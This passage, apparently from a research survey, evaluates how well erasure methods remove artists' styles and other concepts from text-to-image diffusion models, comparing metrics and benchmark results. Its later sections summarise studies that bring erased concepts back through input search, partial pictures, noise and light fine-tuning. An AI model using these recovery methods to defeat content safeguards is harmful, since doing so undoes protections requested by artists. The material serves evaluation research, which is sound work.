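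Semantic Surgery has the best difference in the table, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It estimates whether a listed artist is present in the prompt and adjusts the prompt's embedding before generation begins:

e′ = e − ρ(e_artist − e_empty)

Here ρ runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and e_empty is the embedding of an empty prompt. If the prompt names a kept artist or describes a kitchen, ρ is close to 0 and the embedding is almost unchanged, which is why those scores barely moved. All 100 erased styles remain in the weights. The CLIP difference reasonably measures what users of a hosted service would get when they type a name, but it cannot distinguish a model that has lost a style from one that still has it behind a good gate.

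### Unlearning accuracy and retain accuracy

The benchmark *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) uses trained classifiers instead of distances. Its dataset contains pictures of 20 kinds of object in 50 styles, such as a dog in Van Gogh's style. Researchers first fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the dataset, so that the model can produce every style reliably, and then erase one. The classifiers yield three percentages:

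- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of pictures prompted with the erased style that the classifier does *not* assign to that style.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of pictures prompted with other styles that the classifier assigns to the right style.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share of pictures prompted with objects in which the classifier recognises the right object. (If the target is an object, the two retain accuracies swap roles.)

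A model can easily get a high UA. A classifier that labelled every picture with one of the 50 styles at random would give a UA of 98%, so a model that produced only static could score about as well. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that UCE had a UA of 98.4% in tests on all 50 styles. Its IRA was 60.2% and its CRA was 47.7%, which means more than half the objects were no longer recognisable.

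UA also doesn't measure whether the picture contains what the user asked for. Cheng and colleagues show that after Monet's style was removed with SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the target, some prompts for an object in that style produced pictures without the object. These pictures count as successes if the classifier doesn't label them Monet. CRA may not reflect the failure, because its prompts leave out the erased style.

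IRA, one of the retain accuracies, is an average over the other 49 styles, so it can hide severe damage to one of them. If an erasure destroyed one close neighbour completely and left the other 48 untouched, IRA would fall by about two points. Anyone who cares about a particular neighbour, such as Munch when Van Gogh is removed, needs the score for that neighbour.

### When every method scores 100%

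By 2026, UA no longer distinguished the better methods. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten UnlearnCanvas styles, from crayon drawing and cubism to Monet and Van Gogh, with 5,000 generated pictures per style. Two existing methods, ACE and Receler, reached a UA of 100% on all ten. ACE trains the model's predictions both with and without a prompt, and Receler adds small eraser modules to the network.

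ACE did better than Receler, with an average IRA of 98.0% against 84.1%, and Receler's IRA fell to 72.5% when it erased the cartoon style. Receler also did badly in the hundred-artist test, where erased artists scored 23.25 and kept artists 23.17. Komaei Koma and colleagues added their own technique to both methods, concentrating training on the starting noise most likely to produce the concept. It could not improve UA for either method, so the only visible gains were in retention.

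Their main experiment, on nudity, shows that a single percentage can also miss failures on individual prompts. A diffusion model produces a different picture from each random starting noise, and a benchmark often tries only one per prompt. After ESD, 14.0% of 200 prompts produced nudity with the benchmark's fixed noise, and the rate was 12.75% over 20 other starting points per prompt. One picture per prompt therefore gave a fair estimate of the overall rate but was a poorer guide to individual prompts. For prompts whose benchmark picture contained no nudity, 7% of the further pictures did after ESD and 25% after UCE. The same could happen with styles, since a customer who wants an imitation can generate another picture.

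Most scores also describe a single erasure, but a company would receive removal requests over months. Cheng and colleagues erased six styles one after another. With SalUn, unlearning accuracy (UA) for the first style fell from 84% to 64% by the sixth request, so the style had partly returned without anyone trying to recover it. With their own method, MiM-MU, the first style stayed erased, but average retain accuracy fell from 91% to 67%.

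### Asking a multimodal model or a person

A multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, can name a style without special training. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the style of pictures after erasing Van Gogh and, separately, Kelly McKernan. They also reported an LPIPS score for each erased artist, which they describe as the distance from the artist's real work. Their method, NLCE, and GLoCE both try to edit only the parts of a picture where the target appears.

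| Method | LPIPS, Van Gogh | GPT-5 names Van Gogh | LPIPS, McKernan | GPT-5 names McKernan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 95% | – | 80% |
| UCE | 0.25 | 95% | 0.25 | 80% |
| MACE | 0.25 | 80% | 0.39 | 74% |
| ESD-x | 0.40 | 75% | 0.37 | 81% |
| ESD-u | 0.35 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% |
| GLoCE | 0.43 | 96% | 0.41 | 97% |
| NLCE | 0.45 | 55% | 0.43 | 55% |

GLoCE scores nearly as well as NLCE on LPIPS. But it removed nothing according to GPT-5's labels, because GPT-5 named Van Gogh slightly more often after the edit than before. The simplest explanation is that GLoCE changed the pictures a lot without changing the style, which LPIPS cannot detect. MACE and UCE have the same LPIPS score for Van Gogh, but they differ by 15 points on GPT-5's labels.

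GPT-5 may be wrong, however. In the ESD study, human participants compared imitations of five artists, including McKernan, with real works and gave them an average rating close to the minimum after ESD-x. GPT-5 named McKernan in 81% of pictures after the same method and 80% before it. Part of the conflict may arise because GPT-5, as a classifier, only had to pick the nearest label, and a faint resemblance may be enough for that. This doesn't easily explain why its rate rose to 100% for both artists after ESD-u, the method that scored lowest on erased artists in the hundred-artist test. The increase casts as much doubt on GPT-5's reliability as a judge as it does on the erasure.

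Jia and colleagues compared automatic scores with the ratings of five experts on 4,800 generated images. GPT-4o had an average error of 0.97, only slightly lower than the 1.10 of CLIP, an earlier kind of model. Multimodal models newer than GPT-4o may well do better, but a study that relies on one should first show that it can recognise real works by the artist and reject good works by a similar artist.

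Human ratings come closest to measuring what an illustrator fears, that a customer will accept the imitation. They are slow and expensive, and raters need reference works because few people know an illustrator's style well. The ESD study found that even with references, raters are unsure about real works by the same artist. Raters also judge only the pictures they are shown, so their ratings depend on the prompts as heavily as CLIP scores do.

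### What a model draws when it has never learned the style

The strictest test is whether an edited model behaves like a retain-only model, and none of these instruments measures that directly. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained retain-only models for UnlearnCanvas and measured how far edited models differed from them. Their base model was Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the whole dataset. They trained the retain-only models on the dataset without Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, and repeated this with different random seeds.

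Their measure, FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), depends on how probable each model finds the other's pictures. For a prompt c,

FADE = E_{x∼retain}[log p_retain(x | c) − log p_edited(x | c)] + E_{x∼edited}[log p_edited(x | c) − log p_retain(x | c)]

The first term averages over pictures x from the retain-only model and is large if the edited model assigns them low probability. The second does the same with the two models swapped. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The sum is zero only if the two models produce the same pictures with the same probabilities.

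An invented example shows how FADE differs from UA. Suppose that for the prompt "a dog in Van Gogh style", a retain-only model draws a wavy background 90% of the time and a plain one 10% of the time, and an edited model reverses these percentages. Neither model ever produces Van Gogh's style, so both have a UA of 100%. Each term of FADE is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76, for a total of about 3.5.

Diffusion models don't provide these probabilities directly, so Cho and colleagues estimated them. They added noise to each picture, had both models predict the noise, and compared the squared errors over 100 noise levels. A smaller error indicates that the model assigns the picture a higher probability. The estimate assumes that the gap between this error and the true probability is similar for both models. Sampling noise can make some terms negative, so the researchers took the absolute value of each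 term before adding them.

These results are for Van Gogh. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a reference set, and lower is better.

| Model | UA | Accuracy on other styles | FID | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, nothing erased | 0% | 98% | 49.0 | 108.2 |
| Retain-only | 99% | 93% | 49.8 | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 98% | 66% | 78.9 | 327.8 |
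| ESD | 100% | 72% | 67.8 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 94% | 59.0 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 51% | 102.4 | 149.2 |

The retain-only figure of 1.92 compares two retain-only models with different seeds, so it shows how close to zero a perfect erasure could get. Every edited model scored far higher than this, and higher than the base model, which could still paint like Van Gogh. The same was true for Monet and Picasso, so all twelve attempts failed. The retain-only model's 93% on other styles probably reflects its training without all three artists, rather than harm that removing one style does to the rest. When Van Gogh was the target, Monet and Picasso would count as failures, and those two styles out of 49 account for four of the five lost points.

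The pictures explain the gap. When Cho and colleagues asked a retain-only model for Van Gogh's style, it produced a recognisable style that wasn't the one in the dataset, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background. Retain-only models with other seeds produced much the same thing, apparently because the words in the prompt were enough to lead each model to a similar style. EDiff and ESD instead produced pictures with no particular style, or with styles that varied from one to the next. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the training targets, which teach a model to treat the artist's name as if the prompt specified no style. They point out that this reveals the erasure, because the model fails to produce a consistent style only when the prompt names Van Gogh.

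They found a similar pattern in language models, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Asked for the profession of one author's father, retain-only models favoured plausible guesses such as dermatologist or photographer, and models trained with different seeds tended to agree. Edited models repeated a single word, wrote gibberish or said they didn't know. The standard TOFU score can also miss outright failure. After one attempt at unlearning, it improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is ideal, but the model still recited original answers word for word.

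The image experiment is limited in what it shows about real artists because the retain-only models probably also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data contained plenty of Van Gogh's work. If so, their training left out only the UnlearnCanvas version of his style, and the blue colours and wavy backgrounds of the "invented" style might come partly from his real paintings. The comparison between edited and retain-only models still holds for the UnlearnCanvas version.

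### Is a retain-only model the right target?

If an illustrator's name produces bland pictures after the style is removed, the illustrator has little reason to complain that a retain-only model, trained without the illustrator's work, would have produced brown and blue ones. The bland pictures may even be preferable, because a retain-only model attaches a consistent style to the artist's name, and customers who don't know the artist could mistake that style for the artist's own.

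FADE also counts every difference equally, whether or not it has anything to do with the artist. SalUn left Van Gogh's style recognisable in 74% of pictures and ESD left it recognisable in none, yet their FADE scores were almost the same. SHS had the lowest FADE score of the four methods and the worst image quality. For Van Gogh, the unmodified model scored better on FADE than all four methods, even though nothing had been removed from it.

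The retain-only standard makes more sense for someone who wants to undo the influence of particular data, or to hide that anyone asked for a deletion, because an obvious gap in the model's output would be a failure for either purpose.

For artists, a one-sided version of the comparison would fit better, requiring only that the edited model produce the style no more often than a retain-only model does on any given prompt. Bland pictures would pass, and so would an occasional Van Gogh-like sky in response to "swirling night sky in thick paint", if a model trained without his work draws one as often. The comparison needs a detector that people have checked against real works, and prompts that describe the style as well as prompts that name it. UnlearnCanvas supplies only prompts that name the style, so neither its 100% scores nor the FADE results measure what happens when a user describes Van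 Gogh's style without naming him.

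## Are styles harder to remove than objects or people?

When a prompt names the target, current methods suppress a painter's style about as reliably as an object, and often more reliably. Styles are harder to suppress when a prompt hints at them without the name, and removing them usually does more harm to what a developer wants to keep. People are the easiest targets in most comparisons. This evidence comes from five studies that erased more than one kind of target, all using versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022.

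### When the prompt names the target

The benchmark *UnlearnCanvas* tested nine methods for removing styles and objects in 2024. It measured unlearning accuracy, the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer finds the target. Seven methods scored higher on styles than on objects. The gap was widest for Forget-Me-Not (FMN), a fine-tuning method that scored 88.5% on styles and 45.6% on objects. ESD scored 98.6% on styles and 92.2% on objects. SalUn did about equally well on both, and SPM, which attaches a small adapter to the model, did better on objects (71.3%) than on styles (60.9%).

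However, the styles in this benchmark are unusually uniform. Each picture is a photograph run through an online editor's style filter, so every "Van Gogh" picture received the same treatment. A classifier recognised the style of 98% of the images that a fine-tuned model generated in these styles. When the researchers repeated the exercise with real paintings from WikiArt, the figure was only 56.7%. A filter has fairly clear limits, so in this respect it is more like a discrete concept than like the style of a painter whose work changed over decades.

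The benchmark in *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) includes 40 real artists, 79 everyday objects and 50 celebrities, with a separate classifier for each group. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier did not find the target, even though the prompt named it.

| Model | Artists' styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 32.2 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
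| AC | 86.4 | 16.5 | 71.0 |
| ESD | 98.3 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| UCE | 95.3 | 82.6 | 99.7 |
| MACE | 96.4 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 47.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| FMN (applied to version 2.1) | 76.2 | 5.8 | 22.0 |

In the unedited rows, nearly a third of the style prompts "fail" before any erasure, either because the model cannot imitate the artist or because the classifier cannot recognise the imitation. This makes styles look easier to remove than they are. Even allowing for this, ESD removed styles more thoroughly than objects. Styles still appeared in 1.7% of its pictures, about a fortieth of the original rate, while objects appeared in 10.3%, about a ninth of theirs. Only MACE removed objects more thoroughly than styles.

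Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, found the same pattern in a smaller test of 11 methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for prompts that named the target ranged from 0.93 to 0.98 for styles and from 0.49 to 0.96 for objects. The failures were mostly on cats, dogs and frogs. ESD scored zero on all three but did well on a tench (a freshwater fish), a gas pump and a golf ball. Fuchi and Takagi observe that almost any method could erase a proper noun, but common nouns such as "cat" and "dog" were sometimes difficult.

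Objects may be harder to remove than styles or people largely because of how models learn them. A model learns about dogs from captions that mention puppies, beagles or a walk in the park, so many prompts without the word "dog" can still produce one. It probably learns an artist's style or a celebrity's face largely from captions that include the name, which makes the name a better target for removal. Removing a style may also be more likely to count as a success when a classifier judges the images. A misshapen dog is still recognisable as a dog, but a classifier may no longer label an imitation of Van Gogh as his work if the strokes are smoother and the colours duller.

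*UnlearnCanvas* also tested whether methods could remove only a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping his style for other objects and dogs in other styles. ESD suppressed the combinations 91.4% of the time, but prompts for other objects in the same style then succeeded only 4.9% of the time, and prompts for the same object in other styles 14.7% of the time. After AC, these two success rates were 10.1% and 56.4%. Six of the nine methods damaged the style more than the object, which is further evidence that a named style is not especially hard to suppress. The methods that suppressed the combinations most often were also poor at limiting the damage to those combinations.

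### When the prompt only hints at it

After Fuchi and Takagi used SPM to erase "Van Gogh style" from Stable Diffusion, the prompt "a painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style. "Starry night" is nearly the title of his best-known painting, so it identifies him almost as directly as his name does. Objects can return in the same way. The unedited model drew the Eiffel Tower when asked for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris".

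To test this systematically, they had GPT-4o write prompts that suggested a target without naming it, such as "Lone oak, reaching into a swirling starry night of vibrant orange and yellow". Over up to five rounds of attempts, they selected prompts that made the unedited model produce the target, then gave those prompts to the edited models. A picture scored zero if both a multimodal model and a separate detector found the target in it. Otherwise, its score was its similarity to the unedited model's picture, so a high score required the target to disappear and the rest of the picture to stay similar.

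One method, SDD, severely damaged the model's pictures of everything else. Across the other ten methods, average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.42 for styles, from 0.28 to 0.66 for objects and from 0.52 to 0.75 for celebrities. These scores are the clearest evidence that styles are harder to remove, but they come from only four styles, six objects and four celebrities, with five pictures per prompt.

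The individual targets vary more than the categories do. Van Gogh scored exactly zero with seven of the ten methods, and "dog" scored zero with eight. The fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored between 0.71 and 0.92, in the same range as the tench. Averaged over the ten methods, the scores were:

| Targets | Average score |
|---|---|
| Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai | 0.08 |
| Cat, dog and frog | 0.22 |
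| Four celebrities | 0.62 |
| Tench, gas pump and golf ball | 0.64 |
| Greg Rutkowski | 0.80 |

Fame therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the target is a style or an object. People have painted, described and parodied Van Gogh's work so often that many phrases can evoke it, and the same is true of dogs. Among the celebrities, Donald Trump scored close to zero with three methods (ESD, AC and SalUn), while the other three people never scored below 0.47 with any of the ten. A working illustrator who wants a style removed is probably more like Rutkowski than Van Gogh, which would make the style easier to remove. But Rutkowski is one artist, and Fuchi and Takagi wrote the prompts for him and for the tench by hand, so those prompts may have been weaker hints.

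The results from Wei and colleagues seem to contradict this, but that is because most of their style descriptions didn't work even on the unedited model. They had ChatGPT write short descriptions of each target without its name. After ESD, UCE and MACE, the target was absent from 88% to 94% of pictures for styles and 68% to 78% for objects, which makes styles look better protected against descriptions. But the unedited model already failed to produce a recognisable version of the artist's style 81% of the time with short descriptions and 89% with long ones, compared with 29% and 23% for objects. Fuchi and Takagi's selection removed most prompts that fail on the unedited model from their test.

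Comparing each result with the unedited model gives a fairer picture. These are the percentages of pictures from short descriptions that did contain the target:

| Model | Styles | As a share of unedited | Objects | As a share of unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.6 | – | 70.7 | – |
| ESD | 6.5 | 35% | 32.4 | 46% |
| UCE | 8.4 | 45% | 22.0 | 31% |
| MACE | 11.6 | 62% | 23.6 | 33% |

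Styles kept more of their original rate than objects did after UCE or MACE, but less after ESD. Comparing against the original rate is a rough correction, because classifier errors make up a larger part of a small percentage, but it removes most of the apparent advantage for styles. It isn't useful for celebrities, since short descriptions produced the right person only 4% of the time even before erasure.

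Styles are hard for people to describe as well. Four native English speakers matched a sample of the descriptions to targets, with five choices for each. They were right every time for objects, 93% of the time for celebrities and 80% of the time for styles. The long description of Van Gogh mentions Arles, Saint-Rémy, starry nights, sunflowers and cypress trees before his brushwork. It relies on his subjects, which are part of his style on Goodman's account but not on the narrower definition.

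It is also less clear what counts as a failure to remove a style. If a model draws a dog when the prompt only describes a wagging tail, the erased concept has clearly come back. But even a retain-only model might paint a Van Gogh-like sky if the prompt asked for one. Some of the zeros for famous painters may therefore reflect the prompt more than the erasure, and neither study had a retain-only model for comparison.

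*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) provides a third comparison, using CLIP to recognise 15 artists' styles and 10 objects. With four of the five methods tested, reworded prompts kept more of their original success at producing the target for styles than for objects, although the difference was only about three percentage points for two of those four. However, the rewordings were not equivalent, because the object prompts used a synonym or variety, such as "kitten" or "tabby" for a cat, while the artist prompts used a full description of the style and movement.

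### What else disappears

The harm to neighbouring concepts is better evidence that styles are difficult to remove. Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the five concepts most similar to each target, then measured how often the edited models still produced those concepts when prompted for them by name. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifiers recognised the named concept.

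| Model | Similar styles | Similar objects | Similar celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 68.7 | 94.5 | 82.2 |
| AC | 27.7 | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| ESD | 20.0 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| UCE | 30.2 | 86.0 | 81.4 |
| MACE | 58.1 | 79.4 | 89.5 |

ESD reduced accuracy on similar styles by 71% of its original value, compared with 21% for objects and 17% for celebrities. AC's figure for objects looks better than it should because AC hardly erased the target objects. With MACE, the loss was about 15% for styles and 16% for objects, so erasing a style doesn't have to do much more damage than erasing an object. MACE also removed the named styles almost as well as ESD did.

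Part of the gap may come from the classifiers. The style classifier chooses among 129 classes and recognised only 68.7% of the unedited model's pictures, so many were probably borderline cases that a small change could move into another class. It is also unclear why erasing one person with MACE should make similar people easier to recognise (from 82.2% to 89.5%). Differences of a few points in this table may not mean much. But a fall from 68.7% to 20.0% is too large to dismiss in this way, particularly since the same classifier still recognised most similar styles after MACE.

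Amara and colleagues found greater losses for styles with all five of their methods. They chose the neighbours in advance, two for each artist.

| Model | Similar artists recognised | Similar objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69.0% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 61.0% | 82.7% |
| MACE | 49.2% | 66.4% |
| ESD | 40.3% | 65.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.4% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 22.8% | 65.4% |

AdvUnlearn and Receler both train against prompts designed to bring the target back. This made them good at suppressing the target, but they damaged similar styles much more than similar objects. Receler reduced accuracy by two thirds for similar artists and by less than a quarter for similar objects. In the same test, MACE reduced accuracy by 29% for similar artists and 22% for similar objects, so its even result in the other benchmark may depend on the choice of artists or classifier.

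One example is Edgar Degas and Mary Cassatt, friends who exhibited together with the Impressionists. Erasing Degas noticeably changed the model's version of Cassatt's style. Erasing Monet similarly weakened Camille Pissarro's style, and erasing Wassily Kandinsky removed some of the geometric forms from Kazimir Malevich's. These are example pictures without scores for each pair, but they show the kind of harm that the averages measure. As with Van Gogh and Munch, one painter's influence on the other would not justify a large change under the retain-only standard.

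Erasing an object can damage closely related objects just as badly as erasing a style damages similar styles. After Receler erased "cat", CLIP recognised a tiger in 27% of the pictures that should have shown one, down from 100%. But it still recognised every house and every hot-air balloon. Styles and objects may therefore differ partly in how far the damage spreads.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced CAPE. They erased 50 styles and 50 objects, one at a time, and compared pictures of 24 other concepts before and after each erasure. Eight were near the target, eight at a middle distance and eight far away. For the poster artist Alphonse Mucha, "vintage theatrical poster" was near and "retro pop poster" was far. They measured changes in content and style, and calculated each group's share of the total change. If distance made no difference, each group's share would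 be 33.3%.

| Group | After erasing a style | After erasing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Far | 32.5% | 29.4% |

The table uses CSD to measure changes in style. With Gram-matrix distance instead, erasing a style again affected close and remote concepts almost equally (34.3% and 33.7%), while erasing an object affected close concepts more than remote ones (40.7% and 27.4%). The Gram-matrix test did not include celebrities.

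These are shares, so they don't measure the amount of damage. Suppose erasing a style changed every other picture by 1 unit, while erasing an object changed near pictures by 10 units and far ones by 7. Erasing the object would do more damage everywhere, even though the damage from erasing the style would be spread more evenly. An edit that caused only slight random changes would also produce an even split.

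Wei and colleagues help fill this gap by also testing randomly chosen concepts of the same kind as the target. ESD cut recognition of random styles from 67.5% to 31.3%, a relative loss of 54%, compared with losses of 7% for random objects and about 1% for random celebrities. AC and UCE each reduced recognition of random styles by about 41%, while MACE reduced it by 8%. So with several methods, erasing one artist substantially harms the styles of artists who have no special connection to the target. However, random styles may be more alike than random objects are, since two painters from the benchmark's mostly European list have more in common than a bicycle and a toaster.

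In *UnlearnCanvas*, however, some methods removed filter styles more cleanly than objects. After ESD erased a style, a classifier recognised 81.0% of the other styles, compared with 55.8% of the other objects after ESD erased an object. The gap was similar for UCE. This is probably because the filters are uniform and distinct, so they overlap less than the styles of real artists such as Degas and Cassatt.

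This makes it harder to protect styles by listing the ones to keep. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the eight nearest concepts accounted for only about a third of the measured damage from erasing a style, and about 40% of the damage from erasing an object. A list of close neighbours would therefore miss most of the damage in both cases, with only a modest advantage for objects. Adding concepts to the list can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added more of its relatives, such as the tiger and the panther, to the list of concepts to keep, the model generated the relatives better but gradually began generating cats again. They didn't repeat this with artists, but they found that redirecting Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" instead of to an empty prompt did not reliably protect neighbouring artists.

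### How many layers does an erasure depend on?

One possible reason for the wider damage is that removing a style involves more of the network. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 73 styles, 100 objects and 100 celebrities. For each target, they made an edited model with SPEED, a fast weight-editing method. They then replaced one of the original model's 16 cross-attention layers with the edited version and measured how much this weakened the target, which they took as that layer's contribution to the erasure. They repeated this for every layer and converted the contributions into shares p₁ to p₁₆ that add up to 1, counting any negative contribution as zero.

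Their measure of dispersion is

N = 1 / (16 × Σ pᵢ²)

N would be 1/16, or about 0.06, if only one layer contributed, and 1 if all 16 contributed equally. Multiplying N by 16 gives a rough count of the layers that matter.

| Measure | Styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion N | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Equivalent number of layers | 11.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Share of the strongest layer | 21% | 26% | 72% |
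| Share of the five strongest layers | 66% | 70% | 89% |

Zhang and colleagues found that erasing a style depends on about one more layer than erasing an object does. Celebrities are the clear exception, and by this measure objects are much more like styles than like celebrities. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that styles, unlike objects, do not form compact units that an editor can target.

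Even the celebrity result may partly reflect how it was measured. The researchers scored styles and objects with CLIP, but celebrities with a face detector. CLIP's score can fall gradually as a picture changes. A face detector may stop recognising someone after a fairly small change to the features, so editing one layer could be enough to produce most of the measured effect. The comparison between styles and objects doesn't have this problem, since both were scored with CLIP.

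The sample also excludes the hardest cases, because Zhang and colleagues kept only targets that SPEED had erased successfully, meaning they were recognized in fewer than 3% of 100 pictures. Changing one layer at a time can also miss effects that require two layers to change together. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by swapping in the edited layers cumulatively, strongest first, and found that styles faded more slowly than the other targets as more layers were swapped in.

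A style's dependence on many layers is mainly a problem for methods that edit only a few. UCE and MACE edit all of cross-attention, so a style that depends on 11 layers isn't necessarily harder for them to suppress than a face that depends on four, which is consistent with the high scores for removing named styles. The experiment also shows only where one method's edits take effect when a user prompts for the target. The original model may store much of its information about a style in layers outside cross-attention, which SPEED's edits would leave unchanged.

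## Has an erased style left the model, or does the model only avoid it?

Most of the erasure methods that researchers have tested leave the model able to produce the erased concept. Researchers have recovered erased concepts by searching for inputs that produce them, giving the model part of a picture, and training it a little further. The evidence is strongest for objects. For styles, it comes from a handful of painters, usually Van Gogh. One 2026 comparison suggests that his style returns less readily than an object when researchers train the edited model on other pictures.

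### Searching for what should be gone

The central study is *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, in which Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. A prompt that describes a style without naming it can already bring the style back, but only if someone thinks of the right description. Most of their tests depend less on wording:

- An input search asks whether anything at all still leads to the concept, including artificial words that no person would type.
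- A partly masked picture asks whether the model can fill in the missing piece of an image that shows the concept.
- A half-finished picture asks whether the edited model will complete the concept once the original model has started the image.
- Added noise asks whether the model returns to the concept when random disturbances push generation off its usual course.

Two of the seven methods, RECE and STEREO, have not been described yet. RECE solves directly for new weights, as UCE does, but repeats the edit to remove embeddings that would still produce the concept. STEREO first searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model against them.

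The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept or, in the last column, concepts that the edit should have left alone. The input search is textual inversion, and the half-finished pictures come from the first 10 of the original model's 50 steps.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input search | Half-finished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
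| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods succeed when tested only with ordinary prompts. But after an input search, the classifier detected the concepts UCE had erased in 71.2% of pictures, nearly as often as it detected unerased concepts. UCE seems to have broken the link between the name and the concept but left most of the concept in the model.

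STEREO held up much better, rising only from 0.0% to 6.3%, but it badly damaged the model's ability to draw things it was meant to keep. The unedited model scored about 78% on those concepts, and the model edited with STEREO scored 52.8%, a drop of about a third. Gradient ascent, the hardest method to reverse in most of these tests, did about as much damage.

This damage could make recovery look harder, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly. But the damage can't explain most of the difference. After STEREO, the classifier still recognised unrelated concepts in over half of the pictures, but it recognised the erased concepts in only 6.3%, even with the help of a search.

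The trade-off is also less strict than the extremes suggest. The input search succeeded less than half as often against ESD-u as against ESD-x, although ESD-u did almost no more harm to unrelated concepts. But these "unrelated concepts" are mostly objects, and the hundred-artist test showed that ESD-u does much of its damage to other artists' styles. The last column of the table would therefore mostly miss any damage to Monet's style from erasing Van Gogh's. In example pictures that Lu and colleagues made after erasing Van Gogh, gradient ascent and STEREO interfered most with both a church and Picasso's style.

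### Passing one test and failing another

The model edited with task vectors resisted the input search (6.2%) but could still fill in the masked centre of *The Starry Night*. Averaged over the concepts, the CLIP score between the filled-in area and the erased concept was almost as high after task vectors (25.9) as after ESD-x (26.8). The score was 29.5 for the unedited model and 22.7 for STEREO.

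This test is hard to interpret for a style. The mask covers only about a fifth of the image, and the visible part of a Van Gogh still has his palette and brushwork. A model that had never learned his style might extend the swirls into the gap, much as it would any other texture. The STEREO and gradient ascent models produced little that was meaningful there, so the surroundings aren't enough for every model. However, those are also the two most damaged models. Testing a retain-only model on the same masked painting would help, but the study didn't include one.

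Half-finished pictures revealed different failures. A search for adversarial prompts, different from the input search in the table, succeeded against RECE only 7.2% of the time, but RECE completed 45.4% of the half-finished pictures. STEREO completed 3.2% when the original model had done five steps and 21.2% when it had done ten. In one example, Van Gogh's style returned after UCE even though the original model had done only five steps. At that stage an image has little more than a rough layout and some colour, so the edited model probably supplied most of the brushwork itself.

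Adding noise sometimes brought back the erased concept of a church when both kinds of input search had failed. The rates for this test look high partly because the researchers made 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept. However, they also tried standard sampling programs that add a normal amount of noise, which someone could choose without intending to get around an erasure. With these programs, the erased concepts appeared in 13% to 21% of pictures after UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u.

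The version Lu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 adds another test, in which a small classifier recognises the concept in unfinished images and guides generation towards it. This test revealed traces of concepts even in models that had resisted the other tests. Its results are weaker evidence of what the model retains, because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like and supplies some of that information itself. The researchers conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. Their results support this well for UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD, but much less clearly for gradient ascent.

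### How much of this applies to styles?

Neither the preprint nor the project page for the conference version gives separate results for objects and styles. The preprint is also inconsistent about what its percentages include. The main text mentions a classifier for artistic styles, but an appendix describes the classification results as totals over the objects, excluding styles. The rise from 4.4% to 71.2% after UCE may therefore cover only objects.

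The CLIP scores, which do seem to include the three styles, changed in the same direction. After UCE, the average match with the erased concept was 22.4 for ordinary prompts and 30.7 after the input search. If the three styles had stayed at 22.4, the ten objects would have had to average about 33, well above the unedited model's 30.2. The styles therefore probably recovered to some extent, but this is only an inference from an average.

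More direct evidence comes from studies that changed the edited model's weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used light fine-tuning and found signs that UCE and ESD suppress concepts without removing them. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that models readily relearned Van Gogh's style from a few reference pictures, even where the erasure had seemed robust against prompts. However, the pictures may partly have taught the style anew. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) revived the styles of five famous painters in models that had lost them through pruning, which disables selected weights.

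### Further training on other pictures

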